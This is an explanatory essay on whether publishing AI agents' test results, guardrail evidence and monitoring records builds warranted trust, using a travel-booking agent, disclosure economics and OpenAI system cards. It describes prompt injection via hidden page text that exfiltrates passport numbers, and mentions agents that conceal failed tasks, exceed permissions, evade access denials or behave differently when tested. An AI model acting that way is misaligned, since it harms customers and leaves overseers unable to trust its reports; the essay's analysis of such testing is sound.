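# Publishing Test Results and Monitoring Records for AI Agents, and Whether It Builds Trust

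## AI agents, safety evidence and the meaning of trust

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a browser, files or other software, with limited human direction. Companies that sell agents have a good deal of evidence about how safely the agents work. They test agents before release, measure the limits placed on them, monitor them in real use, and know whether the data agents handle is used to train later models. Some companies publish part of this evidence and others publish almost none. People who argue for publication often expect it to make the public trust the companies more. That expectation raises the separate questions of whether publication has this effect and whether a company that gains trust this way deserves it.

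### Why an agent is more than its model

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but most definitions share a few features. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, counted a system as an agent only if it worked with little oversight, broke a high-level goal into steps itself, changed things outside the conversation, and handled loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. The definition above is broader on the last point, so it covers both a general assistant with free access to someone's computer and an airline's customer-service agent that can only look up tickets and issue refunds, an example from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026).

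An AI agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the cycle as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until the agent finishes the task or needs an answer from a person. A large language model produces text, which the software around it turns into clicks, messages and payments. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and limits the model runs under), the tools, and the environment (the product the agent runs in and the files and websites it can reach). Many agents also have a memory that carries information from one session to the next. A well-trained model can still do damage if its harness is badly configured or a tool gives it too much access.

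A test of the model alone is therefore weak evidence about the agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about a common test in which researchers describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. A deployed agent receives a disorganized mix of documents, file listings and chat messages instead of a tidy description, and its output is a command that other software executes.

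*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tried to measure how much the software around a model matters. Six leading models took four safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, both directly and inside three "scaffolds", the software that wraps a model and organises its work, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds, one in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting and one that uses several agents, each changed average measured safety by less than one percentage point. The third, "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts and hands them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some models changed by much more than the average. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse under map-reduce, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

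These benchmarks cover matters such as bias and truthfulness, not purchases or leaked passwords. Map-reduce also removed the multiple-choice options from most of the questions it passed on. Question format alone moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, so some of the drop may come from the measurement rather than the models. The experiment supports Gringras's conclusion that each configuration needs its own test, but it does not establish the broader claim that agents are less safe than chatbots.

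### An agent that books travel

Suppose an online travel company offers an agent that plans trips and pays for them, using a model that an AI firm trained. The AI firm is the *developer*, the company that builds the model or agent. The travel company is the *deployer*, the business that puts it to use. One company can be both. A customer tells the agent she needs to be in Lisbon from Tuesday to Thursday for under $900. The agent searches for flights, reads hotel pages, checks her calendar, fills in her stored passport number and charges her saved card.

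IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to do them. The travel agent has a large action-space and closely matches IMDA's list of risk factors. It can access personal data, deal with outside systems, change things as well as read them, and take actions that are hard to reverse, such as booking a non-refundable hotel room. The travel company has more choice over the agent's autonomy, since it could require the customer's approval at every step or only for payments above some amount.

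*Pre-deployment testing* means testing an agent's abilities, failures and resistance to attack before release. The developer tests the model, and the travel company, if it is careful, tests the whole agent on copies of booking sites to measure how often it picks the right dates, stays within budget, and asks before paying. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports figures of this kind for a general-purpose agent released in July 2025. That agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the test cases where it should have, and in all of those that involved completing a financial transaction.

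Testers also try *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it obey the attacker. For example, a hotel page might contain invisible text telling the agent to email the guest's passport number to the attacker. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, which is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attackers who succeed within a stated number of attempts. Which one a company reports matters a great deal, because the two can differ widely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of succeeding at least once. It also matters whether the testers attacked the model alone or the model with its protections. In OpenAI's test of attempts to make the agent fetch private data and leak it, the model resisted 67% of the time, without counting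 the filters and other protections around it.

At launch the travel company switches on its *guardrails*, which are measures that limit what an agent does, such as permission limits, filters or required human approvals. The company uses a spending cap, a filter that scans web pages for hidden instructions, and a button the customer must press before any payment. Each produces its own evidence. The company can count the attacks the filter catches and the harmless pages it blocks. It can also count how often customers press the button within a second of seeing it. This measures the customers' behavior, not the model's, and may matter more than anything in the test results. Anthropic notes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval.

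*Post-deployment monitoring* means observing an agent in real use to find failures, misuse and harm. The evidence consists of logs, complaints, refunds and alerts. Monitoring can reveal problems that no test could have caught, such as an agent reserving rooms a day early because a booking site changed its calendar after testing. Another reason for monitoring is that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

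Six months later, the developer wants to train a better model. The recorded sessions are useful for this because they show where the agent failed and how customers corrected it, but they also contain passport numbers, the names of travelling companions and emails from hotel staff. The evidence at this stage is a record of which sessions went into training, what the company removed from them, and who had agreed to this use. Once the new model is in place, the travel company has, strictly speaking, a different agent, and the launch tests were run on the old one.

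### What a company can disclose, and where the evidence can stay

The travel agent's history includes four things a company can disclose: test results, guardrail evidence, monitoring practice, and the use of agents' data in training. Outsiders can check some of these more easily than others. Test results and guardrail evidence are mostly measurements made under conditions the company chose, and another laboratory could in principle repeat them. Monitoring practice includes both the method (who watches, which actions they watch, and how long logs are kept) and the findings, and a company can easily publish the method without the findings. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI promises automated and human review for abuse, but it published the card on launch day, before that review could produce any findings. A statement about training data describes the company's own conduct, which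 outsiders have few ways to check.

Companies can also choose among three levels of access to their evidence. Under *internal assurance*, the company's own staff or board check safety, and the evidence stays inside the company. Under *confidential review*, an outside auditor or a government sees evidence that the public does not. Under *publication*, the public sees it too. A company may use all three for one finding, with different levels of detail. The travel company might publish its attack success rate, show an auditor the wording of the attacks, and keep the raw logs private because they contain passport numbers.

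Companies have good reasons to divide evidence this way. OpenAI left the details of successful attacks out of its card to avoid helping future attackers. But a company with poor results could also cite security as a reason to withhold them, and someone who sees only the public part cannot tell the difference. Publishing results also does not verify them. Anthropic concedes that companies test their agents' resistance to prompt injection by their own methods, without independent verification.

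### Model cards and system cards

Companies publish such evidence in documents that descend from *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggested that developers release each model with a "model card". The card would have nine sections over one or two pages, including intended uses and test results for separate groups of people, such as age groups or skin types. Their two sample cards described a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. In February 2022 Meta published a prototype "system card" for the ranking of Instagram's feed. It covered a whole system because, according to Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), products combine many models with other software, and the same model can do different work in different products. The accompanying paper by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022),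 *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. OpenAI used the same name for the document appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but focused on the dangers that testers had found and the safeguards against them. A *system card* now usually means a document that a company publishes with a model or agent to report its tests, limits and safeguards. The ChatGPT agent card of 2025 applied the format to an agent, which few developers have done. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, made part of this practice a legal requirement. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a transparency report with each new model, and large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a system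 card or model card can fulfil these duties.

### Who could use the evidence

Mitchell and colleagues had many kinds of readers in mind, from software developers to people affected by a model. For agents, five audiences matter most, and they need rather different things.

Users constantly make small decisions. The customer bound for Lisbon must decide whether to save her card, whether to let the agent read her email, and which bookings to check herself. A business customer, such as an employer buying the travel agent for its staff, can compare vendors, write conditions into the contract or refuse to connect certain tools. It often has to do this with incomplete information. Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business configures an agent on someone else's platform, neither side fully controls or sees what the other has contributed.

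Agents also affect people who never chose to use them. The travelling companion's passport number is in the agent's memory, and the owner of a small guesthouse may lose a weekend's income to its mistaken bookings. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that such people could use a model card to pursue remedies, but they would first need to know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 products they studied.

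Researchers can repeat a test, find its flaws and compare companies if they get the method as well as the score. Gringras's result on question formats shows why a score alone is of little use to them. Regulators can check a company's statements against its legal duties and order changes, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) argues that they cannot assess safety reliably while every company reports in its own way. It would be hard to serve all five audiences with a single document, because the table a researcher needs would mean little to most travellers.

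### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

*Trust* is an audience's willingness to rely on a company or an agent, and *trustworthiness* is whether the company or agent deserves that reliance. Either can change without the other. Trustworthiness also depends on the task, and *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) defines it that way. The travel agent may well deserve trust to find flights but not to pay for them.

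*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness. The idea goes back to the researchers Lee and See. As *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) recounts, they described how too much trust leads people to misuse a system and too little leads them not to use a helpful one. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) compares B, how trustworthy a person believes an agent to be, with W, how trustworthy it actually is. Trust is appropriate when B = W, excessive when B > W and insufficient when B < W. Nobody can measure W directly. Test results and monitoring records are attempts to estimate it, and customers have to form B from whatever information reaches them.

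A report can push B the wrong way even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the travel company announces that its agent asked before paying in all 2,000 test bookings, but it has since connected a partner's one-click hotel service that takes the money before the approval step. The customer sees the figure and stops checking her bookings, trusting the agent more although it has become less safe. A certificate for the security of the company's offices can also raise her trust, even though it has no bearing on how the agent behaves. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls signals that shape trust without reflecting what they seem to reflect "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues". Critics use the term *safety-washing* when a company presents its product or itself as safer than the evidence supports. Staufer and colleagues see a weaker form of it among agent developers,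 who publish high-level safety frameworks but are selective about releasing the test evidence needed to assess the risk.

Suppose instead that the company publishes a monitoring record showing that the agent booked the wrong date for 400 of 50,000 trips, nearly all involving flights that land after midnight. The customer, who used to let the agent pay unsupervised, starts approving overnight flights herself and leaves the rest to the agent. Her trust in the agent has fallen, as it should have. The disclosure did exactly what calibration requires, though a sales department might count it as a failure. She may also think better of the company for telling her. Trust in an agent and trust in its maker can move in opposite directions, and a survey question about "trust" alone won't distinguish between them.

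Publishing a report often leaves the customer's trust unchanged. She may never open it, or she may read that the attack success rate is 4% and not know whether that is good. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that people will blindly accept or flatly reject even a perfectly safe system if they don't understand it. But unchanged trust is sometimes the right response. The customer may have already judged the agent's reliability correctly, so an accurate report gives her no reason to change her mind. Or she may suspect that the company would have published much the same report about a worse agent. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) counts trust as *warranted* only if a change in the system's trustworthiness would have changed the trust. By that standard, a customer's trust in the travel agent is unwarranted if she would have trusted a careless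 one equally, even if she happens to trust it to the right degree.

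## When theory says published results should be believed

A company that publishes a good safety result may have a safe agent, an easy test, or several worse results it has not published. Economists have studied how well an audience can tell these cases apart since the early 1980s, mostly using examples about ordinary goods and company accounts. They found that under certain strict conditions, no company can gain by hiding a bad result, even if no law requires it to publish. When those conditions don't all hold, what a customer should believe depends on which of them fails.

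### Three firms and the meaning of silence

Suppose three firms sell agents that book travel. In a standard test, prompt injections succeed against Firm A's agent 1% of the time, against Firm B's 14% and against Firm C's 21%. Customers know the three results but not which firm got which, and they pay more for an agent they believe is safer. Publishing costs nothing, and nobody can lie about a result.

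If all three firms stay silent, customers can only assume that each has the average attack success rate of 12%. That benefits B and C, whose rates are higher, but A does better by publishing its 1%. Customers then know that the silent firms are B and C, whose average is 17.5%. B's rate is 14%, so it now does better by publishing too. That leaves only C, and customers know its rate is 21% whether or not it publishes.

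Economists call this process *unraveling*. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describe a version that needs only one firm and one announcement. Grossman imagines a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may label a box vaguely but not falsely. A box labelled "at least six" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A box with no label must be empty. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best to tell them everything.

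Grossman thought the case of many competing sellers was fairly obvious. He was more interested in a monopolist with a new product, since buyers know least about new products and have no past dealings to learn from. AI agents fit that description fairly well. The reasoning also applies to statements that are true but vague. If a company announces that its agent resisted "at least 80%" of attacks, the customer should assume it resisted exactly 80%.

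In Milgrom's model, the buyer must be able to verify both the facts the seller reports and the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so detect any withholding. Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, a law requiring it adds nothing useful to a law against lying. But he told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", because the theorem fails once disclosure has a cost.

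### Doubt about whether a test exists, and the cost of publishing it

The customers in the example knew that every firm had a result. In practice, a company that publishes nothing may have a bad result or none at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. According to *Essays on Disclosure*, by the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia (2001), one answer is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has the information.

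A larger market shows how this protects bad results. Suppose there are nine firms, three each like A, B and C, and only one firm of each type has run the test. Customers know these proportions but not which firms have tested. The tested A firm publishes its 1%. The eight silent firms have an average attack success rate of 13.4%, so the tested B firm, with a rate of 14%, stays silent. The tested C firm also stays silent, and customers assume it is much safer than it is. Unraveling stops after one step. The two untested A firms are worse off because they have no results to publish, and customers assume they are as risky as the average silent firm.

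*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* extends the point to witnesses and anyone else whose knowledge the audience has to guess at. The point applies especially to failures after launch, because outsiders often don't know whether one occurred. A legal duty to test would remove some of the doubt. California's SB 53 does this in a limited way, because outsiders know that large developers should have assessments of catastrophic risk.

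Harm from disclosure has a similar effect. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, a manager who discloses information harms the firm, typically because competitors can use it. Suppose publishing hurts each of the three original firms as much as if customers thought its attack success rate were five points higher. A still publishes, since 1 plus 5 is well below the 12% customers would otherwise assume. Publishing would leave B with the equivalent of 19%, which is worse than the 17.5% average customers would assume if it stayed silent alongside C, so neither publishes. Customers correctly infer that B and C are both worse than A, but can't tell which of the two is worse.

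A firm can avoid part of the problem by committing to a disclosure policy before it sees the result. Verrecchia observes that firms which decide afterward often do worse than if they had committed to publish everything or nothing. For an AI company, announcing a test in advance and promising to publish the outcome would also remove doubt about whether the test exists. But a company that must publish every test it runs can avoid bad news by running fewer tests. Verrecchia mentions work by Matthews and Postlewaite on how a duty to report information affects a manager's willingness to gather it. A rule that requires publication therefore probably also needs to specify which tests a company must run.

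### Claims that nobody can check

Unraveling also depends on an effective ban on lying. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check. Such statements can sometimes be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability and the employer will learn nothing.

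A company that says its agent is safe is usually closer to the second Sally, because it wants the sale whether or not the claim is true. But its interests may not conflict completely with the customer's, because a customer who relies too heavily on a weak agent will demand refunds, and perhaps sue. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can communicate, but only in broad categories, and that the talk can be more informative when their interests are closer.

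A small example shows why the categories must be broad. Suppose an agent's safety, *t*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Customers want to rely on the agent as much as *t* warrants, but the company wants them to rely on it as if its safety were *t* + 0.1. An exact figure can't be credible, because customers would subtract 0.1, the company would add another 0.1 to make up for it, and so on. Two labels can be credible if the company calls the agent "basic" when *t* is below 0.3 and "advanced" when it is above. Customers then take "basic" to mean 0.15 and "advanced" to mean 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company with *t* at exactly 0.3 would like customers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no preference between the labels. A company with a lower *t* prefers the honest label "basic", because "advanced" would exaggerate more than it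 wants, and a company with a higher *t* prefers "advanced". A third label isn't possible when the company wants to exaggerate by 0.1, and if it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even two labels would fail.

A listener can also always ignore cheap talk altogether and still be acting rationally. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, but it is less absurd for a traveller reading a vendor's marketing.

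Most statements about AI safety fall between the two theories. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the ends of a continuum. Inventing a test result is riskier for a company than making a vague boast, because it could lead to a lawsuit and anger the company's own staff. How much riskier depends on how likely someone is to find out.

Grossman suggests that when buyers can't verify quality in advance, a seller can instead offer a guarantee against something they can observe later. The travel company could promise to pay for every wrong booking. That promise would be expensive for a firm with a careless agent, and customers who saw a rival refuse to make it would suspect that its agent was careless. But Grossman's basic proof assumes that buyers don't influence the chance of a breakdown, and a customer can cause a wrong booking by typing the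 wrong month. A guarantee against data leaks would also be hard to claim on, because a person whose passport number leaks may never learn which agent leaked it.

### How far a clean report should change someone's mind

The results discussed so far have been either fully checkable or not checkable at all. Most real test reports are partly checkable, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a way to measure how strong they are as evidence.

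Suppose a customer thinks there is a 0.60 probability that an agent is safe. A safe agent yields a clean report 95% of the time. An unsafe one yields a clean report 70% of the time, because the company chose the attacks itself and chose ones that its filters already catch. Out of 100 such agents, 60 are safe and 57 of those get clean reports. The other 40 are unsafe and 28 of them get clean reports too. The probability that an agent with a clean report is safe is therefore

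57 / (57 + 28) = 0.67.

The customer has learned hardly anything from the report. Now suppose an outside laboratory picks the attacks and repeats the test, so that only 20% of unsafe agents, or 8 of the 40, get a clean report. The probability that an agent with a clean report is safe then rises to 57 / (57 + 8) = 0.88, even if the report's wording stays the same. Raising the pass rate among safe agents would have helped much less. If every safe agent passed but 70% of unsafe ones still did, the probability would rise only to 0.68.

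The company could largely make up for weak tests by publishing more of them, provided the tests are independent. Five independent clean reports from weak tests would raise belief to 0.87, nearly as high as a single checked report would. But if the same team designed all five tests and overlooked the same kind of attack each time, the unsafe agents that passed the first test would pass the rest, and belief should stay near 0.67 however many reports the company published.

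Selecting which results to publish does even more damage. Milgrom also considered a seller who has many pieces of data and shows the most favourable ones to a buyer who can take in only a few. Milgrom's buyer expects this and assumes that anything missing is no better than the weakest item shown, but a real customer may not. Suppose the company runs the good test, which only 20% of unsafe agents pass, five times with independent results, and publishes one clean outcome. The chance that an unsafe agent passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A customer who thinks there was only one test will put the probability that the agent is safe at 0.88, when it should be 0.69. An auditor who confirms that the published result is genuine establishes very little without also asking how many other results there were.

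Bad news can also get lost in a long document by accident. Grossman noticed this in American securities law, which requires companies issuing shares to disclose everything material to a buyer. Because the companies fear lawsuits, they disclose an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and readers have to sort through it. Grossman warned that such disclosures could become too noisy to reveal the seller's quality.

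Announcing good news can backfire, even when the news is true, if it is too easy to obtain. Harbaugh and To (2005) showed that when an audience has some information of its own about the sender, the worst sender with a piece of good news gains the most from announcing it, so the announcement can make a better sender look bad. A respected company might reasonably choose not to mention a security badge that any mediocre rival could earn. In their model, the problem is smaller if a third party releases the news or a rule requires its release.

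Publishing test results will not, on average, make customers trust companies more if those customers start with an accurate view and reason correctly, a point that people who expect publication to build trust tend to overlook. With the weak test, 85 agents in 100 get a clean report, and customers put the chance that each of these is safe at 0.67. The other 15 fail, and customers put the chance for each of them at 0.20. The average is 0.60, the same as before the test. With the checked test, the two beliefs are 0.88 and 0.09, and the average is again 0.60. Trust moves from the unsafe agents to the safe ones. Average trust can rise if people were too pessimistic to begin with, or if the prospect of publication makes companies build safer agents, but these are separate effects and each needs its own evidence.

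### O'Neill and Nguyen on transparency

The philosopher Onora O'Neill reached a similar view without the arithmetic. In the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2002 and in later talks, O'Neill argued that the goal should be more trustworthiness, and evidence that lets ordinary people judge who deserves their trust and in which matters. More trust is a poor goal, on this view, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. By this standard, publishing an agent's errors succeeds if the traveller who reads about them stops letting the agent pay for overnight flights.

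O'Neill also doubted that openness makes people more honest. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, quotes O'Neill's warning that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". Head teachers and employers, for example, write bland, uninformative reports and references. An AI company's engineers could easily do the same in an incident report they know will be published.

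Nguyen takes this further, looking mainly at experts who must answer to the public. Experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow. If they may do only what they can justify to non-experts, they will either invent more presentable reasons or stop using part of their expertise. Nguyen adds that some reasons are hard to explain to anyone without a particular community's shared background. For example, an experienced tester might find an agent's behaviour slightly odd and want to spend two weeks finding out why, with no figure to show for it yet. A manager who has to publish a single score every quarter may prefer that the tester spend those weeks on the score.

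The objection is serious, but several replies limit it, and Nguyen concedes the main one. According to the summary for the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*, transparency roots out corruption as well as inhibiting skill, and Nguyen concludes that people need both trust and transparency and must accept a painful compromise. For companies that sell agents, transparency probably matters more, because the experts work for the seller. Testers may have bonuses that depend on the launch date, in which case their unexplained judgements deserve less deference.

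Another reply is that companies can publish measurements, whereas O'Neill's examples are prose written by people with something to protect. A measured attack success rate, published with its method, leaves less room for evasion, although a company still has plenty of room in choosing the test. A company can also publish technical evidence for other experts to examine without claiming that every traveller will understand it. This answers much of Nguyen's worry about experts having to simplify their reasons, but it leaves the traveller relying on yet another group of experts. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk raises that problem about governments that use algorithms, arguing that transparency can make citizens dependent on specialists when it was supposed to empower them. Pamuk would prefer explanations designed to help the public scrutinise those in power.

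Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, doubt that openness about an algorithm's inner workings is the right target. They argue that being able to help people understand why a decision is correct serves trustworthiness better. Their argument is about individual decisions, so it applies only partly to safety records. Even with a good explanation of why the agent chose one flight, the customer can learn how often it chooses wrongly only from a count of its errors.

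### The case for verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) offers the most developed practical answer to these difficulties. Its 59 authors, from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, had seen AI companies adopt nonbinding ethical principles that outsiders could not check. They point out that airline passengers trust the laws, technologies and institutions that keep flying safe, though these sometimes fail, rather than aircraft makers' publicity campaigns about safety.

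They propose that developers make *verifiable claims*, which they define as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They don't ask for mathematical proof. "In 1,000 attacks of the types listed here, the version released on 3 March disclosed a passport number 14 times" is verifiable if someone outside the company can access the agent or the logs. "We take your security seriously" is not, because nothing would count against it. In the language of the economic models, replacing such assurances with verifiable claims turns cheap talk into evidence and lowers the share of unsafe agents that can produce a clean report.

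Brundage and colleagues make ten recommendations, grouped under institutions, software and hardware. Some would help outsiders find faults, such as outside audits, rewards for people who report safety flaws, and more computing power for academic researchers. Others would produce better evidence, such as records of how a system was built and operated, and precise measurements of the computing power a project used. Part of the purpose is to let companies check one another. A developer that can see its rivals taking care has less reason to cut corners to keep up, even if the public never reads any of the evidence.

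They acknowledge that some important claims can't be verified and that verification alone does not give companies a reason to behave well, so governments and standards bodies still have a role. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter article by several of the same people, adds that trust in technology rests mostly on competence and reliability, whereas trust in people also rests on their motives, which these measures mostly don't address. It says that developers should be able to earn trust "if they are trustworthy". That condition is important because a system of checks that raised everyone's reputation would not be working.

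Avin and colleagues also describe a case in which unraveling should fail. A developer that reports its own accident damages its reputation and can't be sure that competitors will report theirs. Staying silent is less damaging, because the public usually doesn't know there was an accident and so doesn't assume the worst, as the simple theory predicts it would. Avin and colleagues suggest that until reporting is compulsory, companies could report accidents anonymously to a trusted third party. Engineers could then learn from the failures, though customers still wouldn't know which companies to avoid.

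### Predictions that evidence could test

If these arguments are right, readers who understand how testing works should trust an agent more after one good result that an outsider has checked than after fifty pages from the company alone, and another fifty pages from the company should add little. Verification should also make bad results lower trust more, as in the example, where belief after a failed test fell to 0.09 instead of 0.20. If readers respond to a document's length or official-looking format as strongly as to outside checking, publication may be raising trust without giving readers better reasons for it.

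The theory also implies that only informed audiences will punish silence. A corporate buyer who knows that a standard test exists and costs little to run and publish should think less of a vendor that withholds its result. A traveller who has never heard of prompt injection will not notice that a figure is missing, and laboratory experiments can test whether people draw the right inference even when someone points out the gap. Silence should hurt a company more once a law or a news story reveals that results exist. Companies with middling results are then the most informative to watch, since the best already have reason to publish and the worst gain nothing by it. If the middling companies stay silent and informed buyers treat them no differently, unraveling is a poor description of the market for AI agents.

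## Results of tests before launch and evidence for guardrails

A good test result should reassure customers less if an unsafe agent could easily have achieved it too. Readers can judge that only if the company describes the test as well as the score. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent shows how much a fairly open company disclosed about its tests. The product is long out of date, but few developers have published as much about a whole agent.

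### OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined a research tool, a remote browser the model could click through, a terminal for running code, and connections to accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI tested the underlying model for common chatbot faults, such as hateful answers and invented facts, and for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. It also tested whether the agent would obey instructions hidden in a web page, make serious mistakes, or carry out harmful tasks for its user.

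The agent scored at least 98.8% in every category of OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests. These scores are almost uninformative because, as OpenAI wrote, the set had become too easy to reveal changes in safety. On a newer set that resembled real conversations, scores ranged from 80.3% for threatening harassment to 98.9% for extremism.

The prompt injection scores vary even more with the choice of test. The percentages below are the share of cases in which the model resisted. Operator was OpenAI's earlier browser agent.

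| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3 model) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions, text browser, artificial examples | 99.5% | not given |
| Ignoring planted instructions, visual browser, scenarios from human testers | 95% | 89% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 67% | 75% |

OpenAI published all four results, including two in which the new agent did worse than the old one, when it could have quoted only the 99.5%. It also disclosed that the agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, 89% of the time, compared with 98% for Operator.

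OpenAI placed several guardrails around the model. Automated filters checked for injected instructions, and the agent asked for confirmation before making purchases or sending emails. A "watch mode" paused the agent if the user looked away while it was logged into an email or bank account. OpenAI also restricted what the terminal could fetch from the internet and switched off the agent's memory so that an attacker could not extract data from it. OpenAI reported a measured success rate only for the confirmations. It considered that figure, 91%, an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test.

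A reader can't infer how many of the attacks that fooled the model would have got through the whole product. It might be almost none or almost all. The card also doesn't give the number of cases in each injection test or how often the filters blocked harmless pages.

OpenAI did publish this kind of figure for its biological safeguards. One filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second, slower one checked whether an answer was dangerous. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the second filter caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was actually dangerous. The model itself answered safely in 87.9% of cases when experts tried to extract dangerous material. Only a test of the complete system would show how many dangerous answers get through. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the two filters gives about 2%, but that estimate is unreliable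 because OpenAI measured the rates on different examples, and a request that gets past the model may well get past the filters too.

### The GPT-6.2 cards of late 2026

By November 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models, developers had more risks to test for. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the GPT-6.2 system cards cover whether agents get around explicit denials of access, conceal obstacles that stopped them from finishing a task, exceed their permissions in realistic workplaces, and carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. In the 2025 card, the danger came mostly from attackers and malicious users, and the agent's own failings were mistakes such as buying the wrong product. The newer tests also cover agents that break rules to get a task done. These results would matter to a travel company, for example, because an agent that hides its failure to reserve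 a hotel room may leave a customer with nowhere to stay.

The newer GPT-6.2 cards have a different limitation because they describe models that other businesses can build into their own agents, whereas the ChatGPT agent card described one product with its own browser and confirmation step. OpenAI writes that it is still extending its tests to longer sessions and to more of the software that models run in. A travel company building on GPT-6.2 can learn from the card how the model tends to behave when something blocks it, but the company still has to test its own spending cap.

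Resistance to prompt injection has improved, but it still depends on the type of attack. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. It therefore failed against 1 in 10,000 direct attacks and about 1 in 35 indirect ones. Indirect attacks arrive in material the agent reads, so an agent that reads hotel pages all day mostly faces this kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model.

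### Trials and attempts

A perfect score can hide a substantial failure rate if there were few trials. Suppose the travel company runs 300 test bookings and the agent never pays without asking. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

An agent that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. The company can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. Over 50,000 real bookings, a 1% failure rate would mean 500 payments that no customer approved. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

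OpenAI tested by hand whether ChatGPT agent would mistakenly share sensitive data in eight risky tasks, and the agent passed all eight. With so few tasks, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 31%. The agent also got a perfect score on confirming financial transactions, but OpenAI didn't report the number of trials, so readers can't calculate a limit for that test. The same system card does give trial numbers for some other tests, such as 30 runs in each configuration of a simulated cyberattack on an online shop.

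The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't all repeat the same situation. Three hundred bookings on one hotel website count as far fewer than 300 independent trials, and they provide little evidence of how the agent would perform on other websites.

Attackers, unlike testers, need only one success. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, an attacker who makes 15 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

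1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26.

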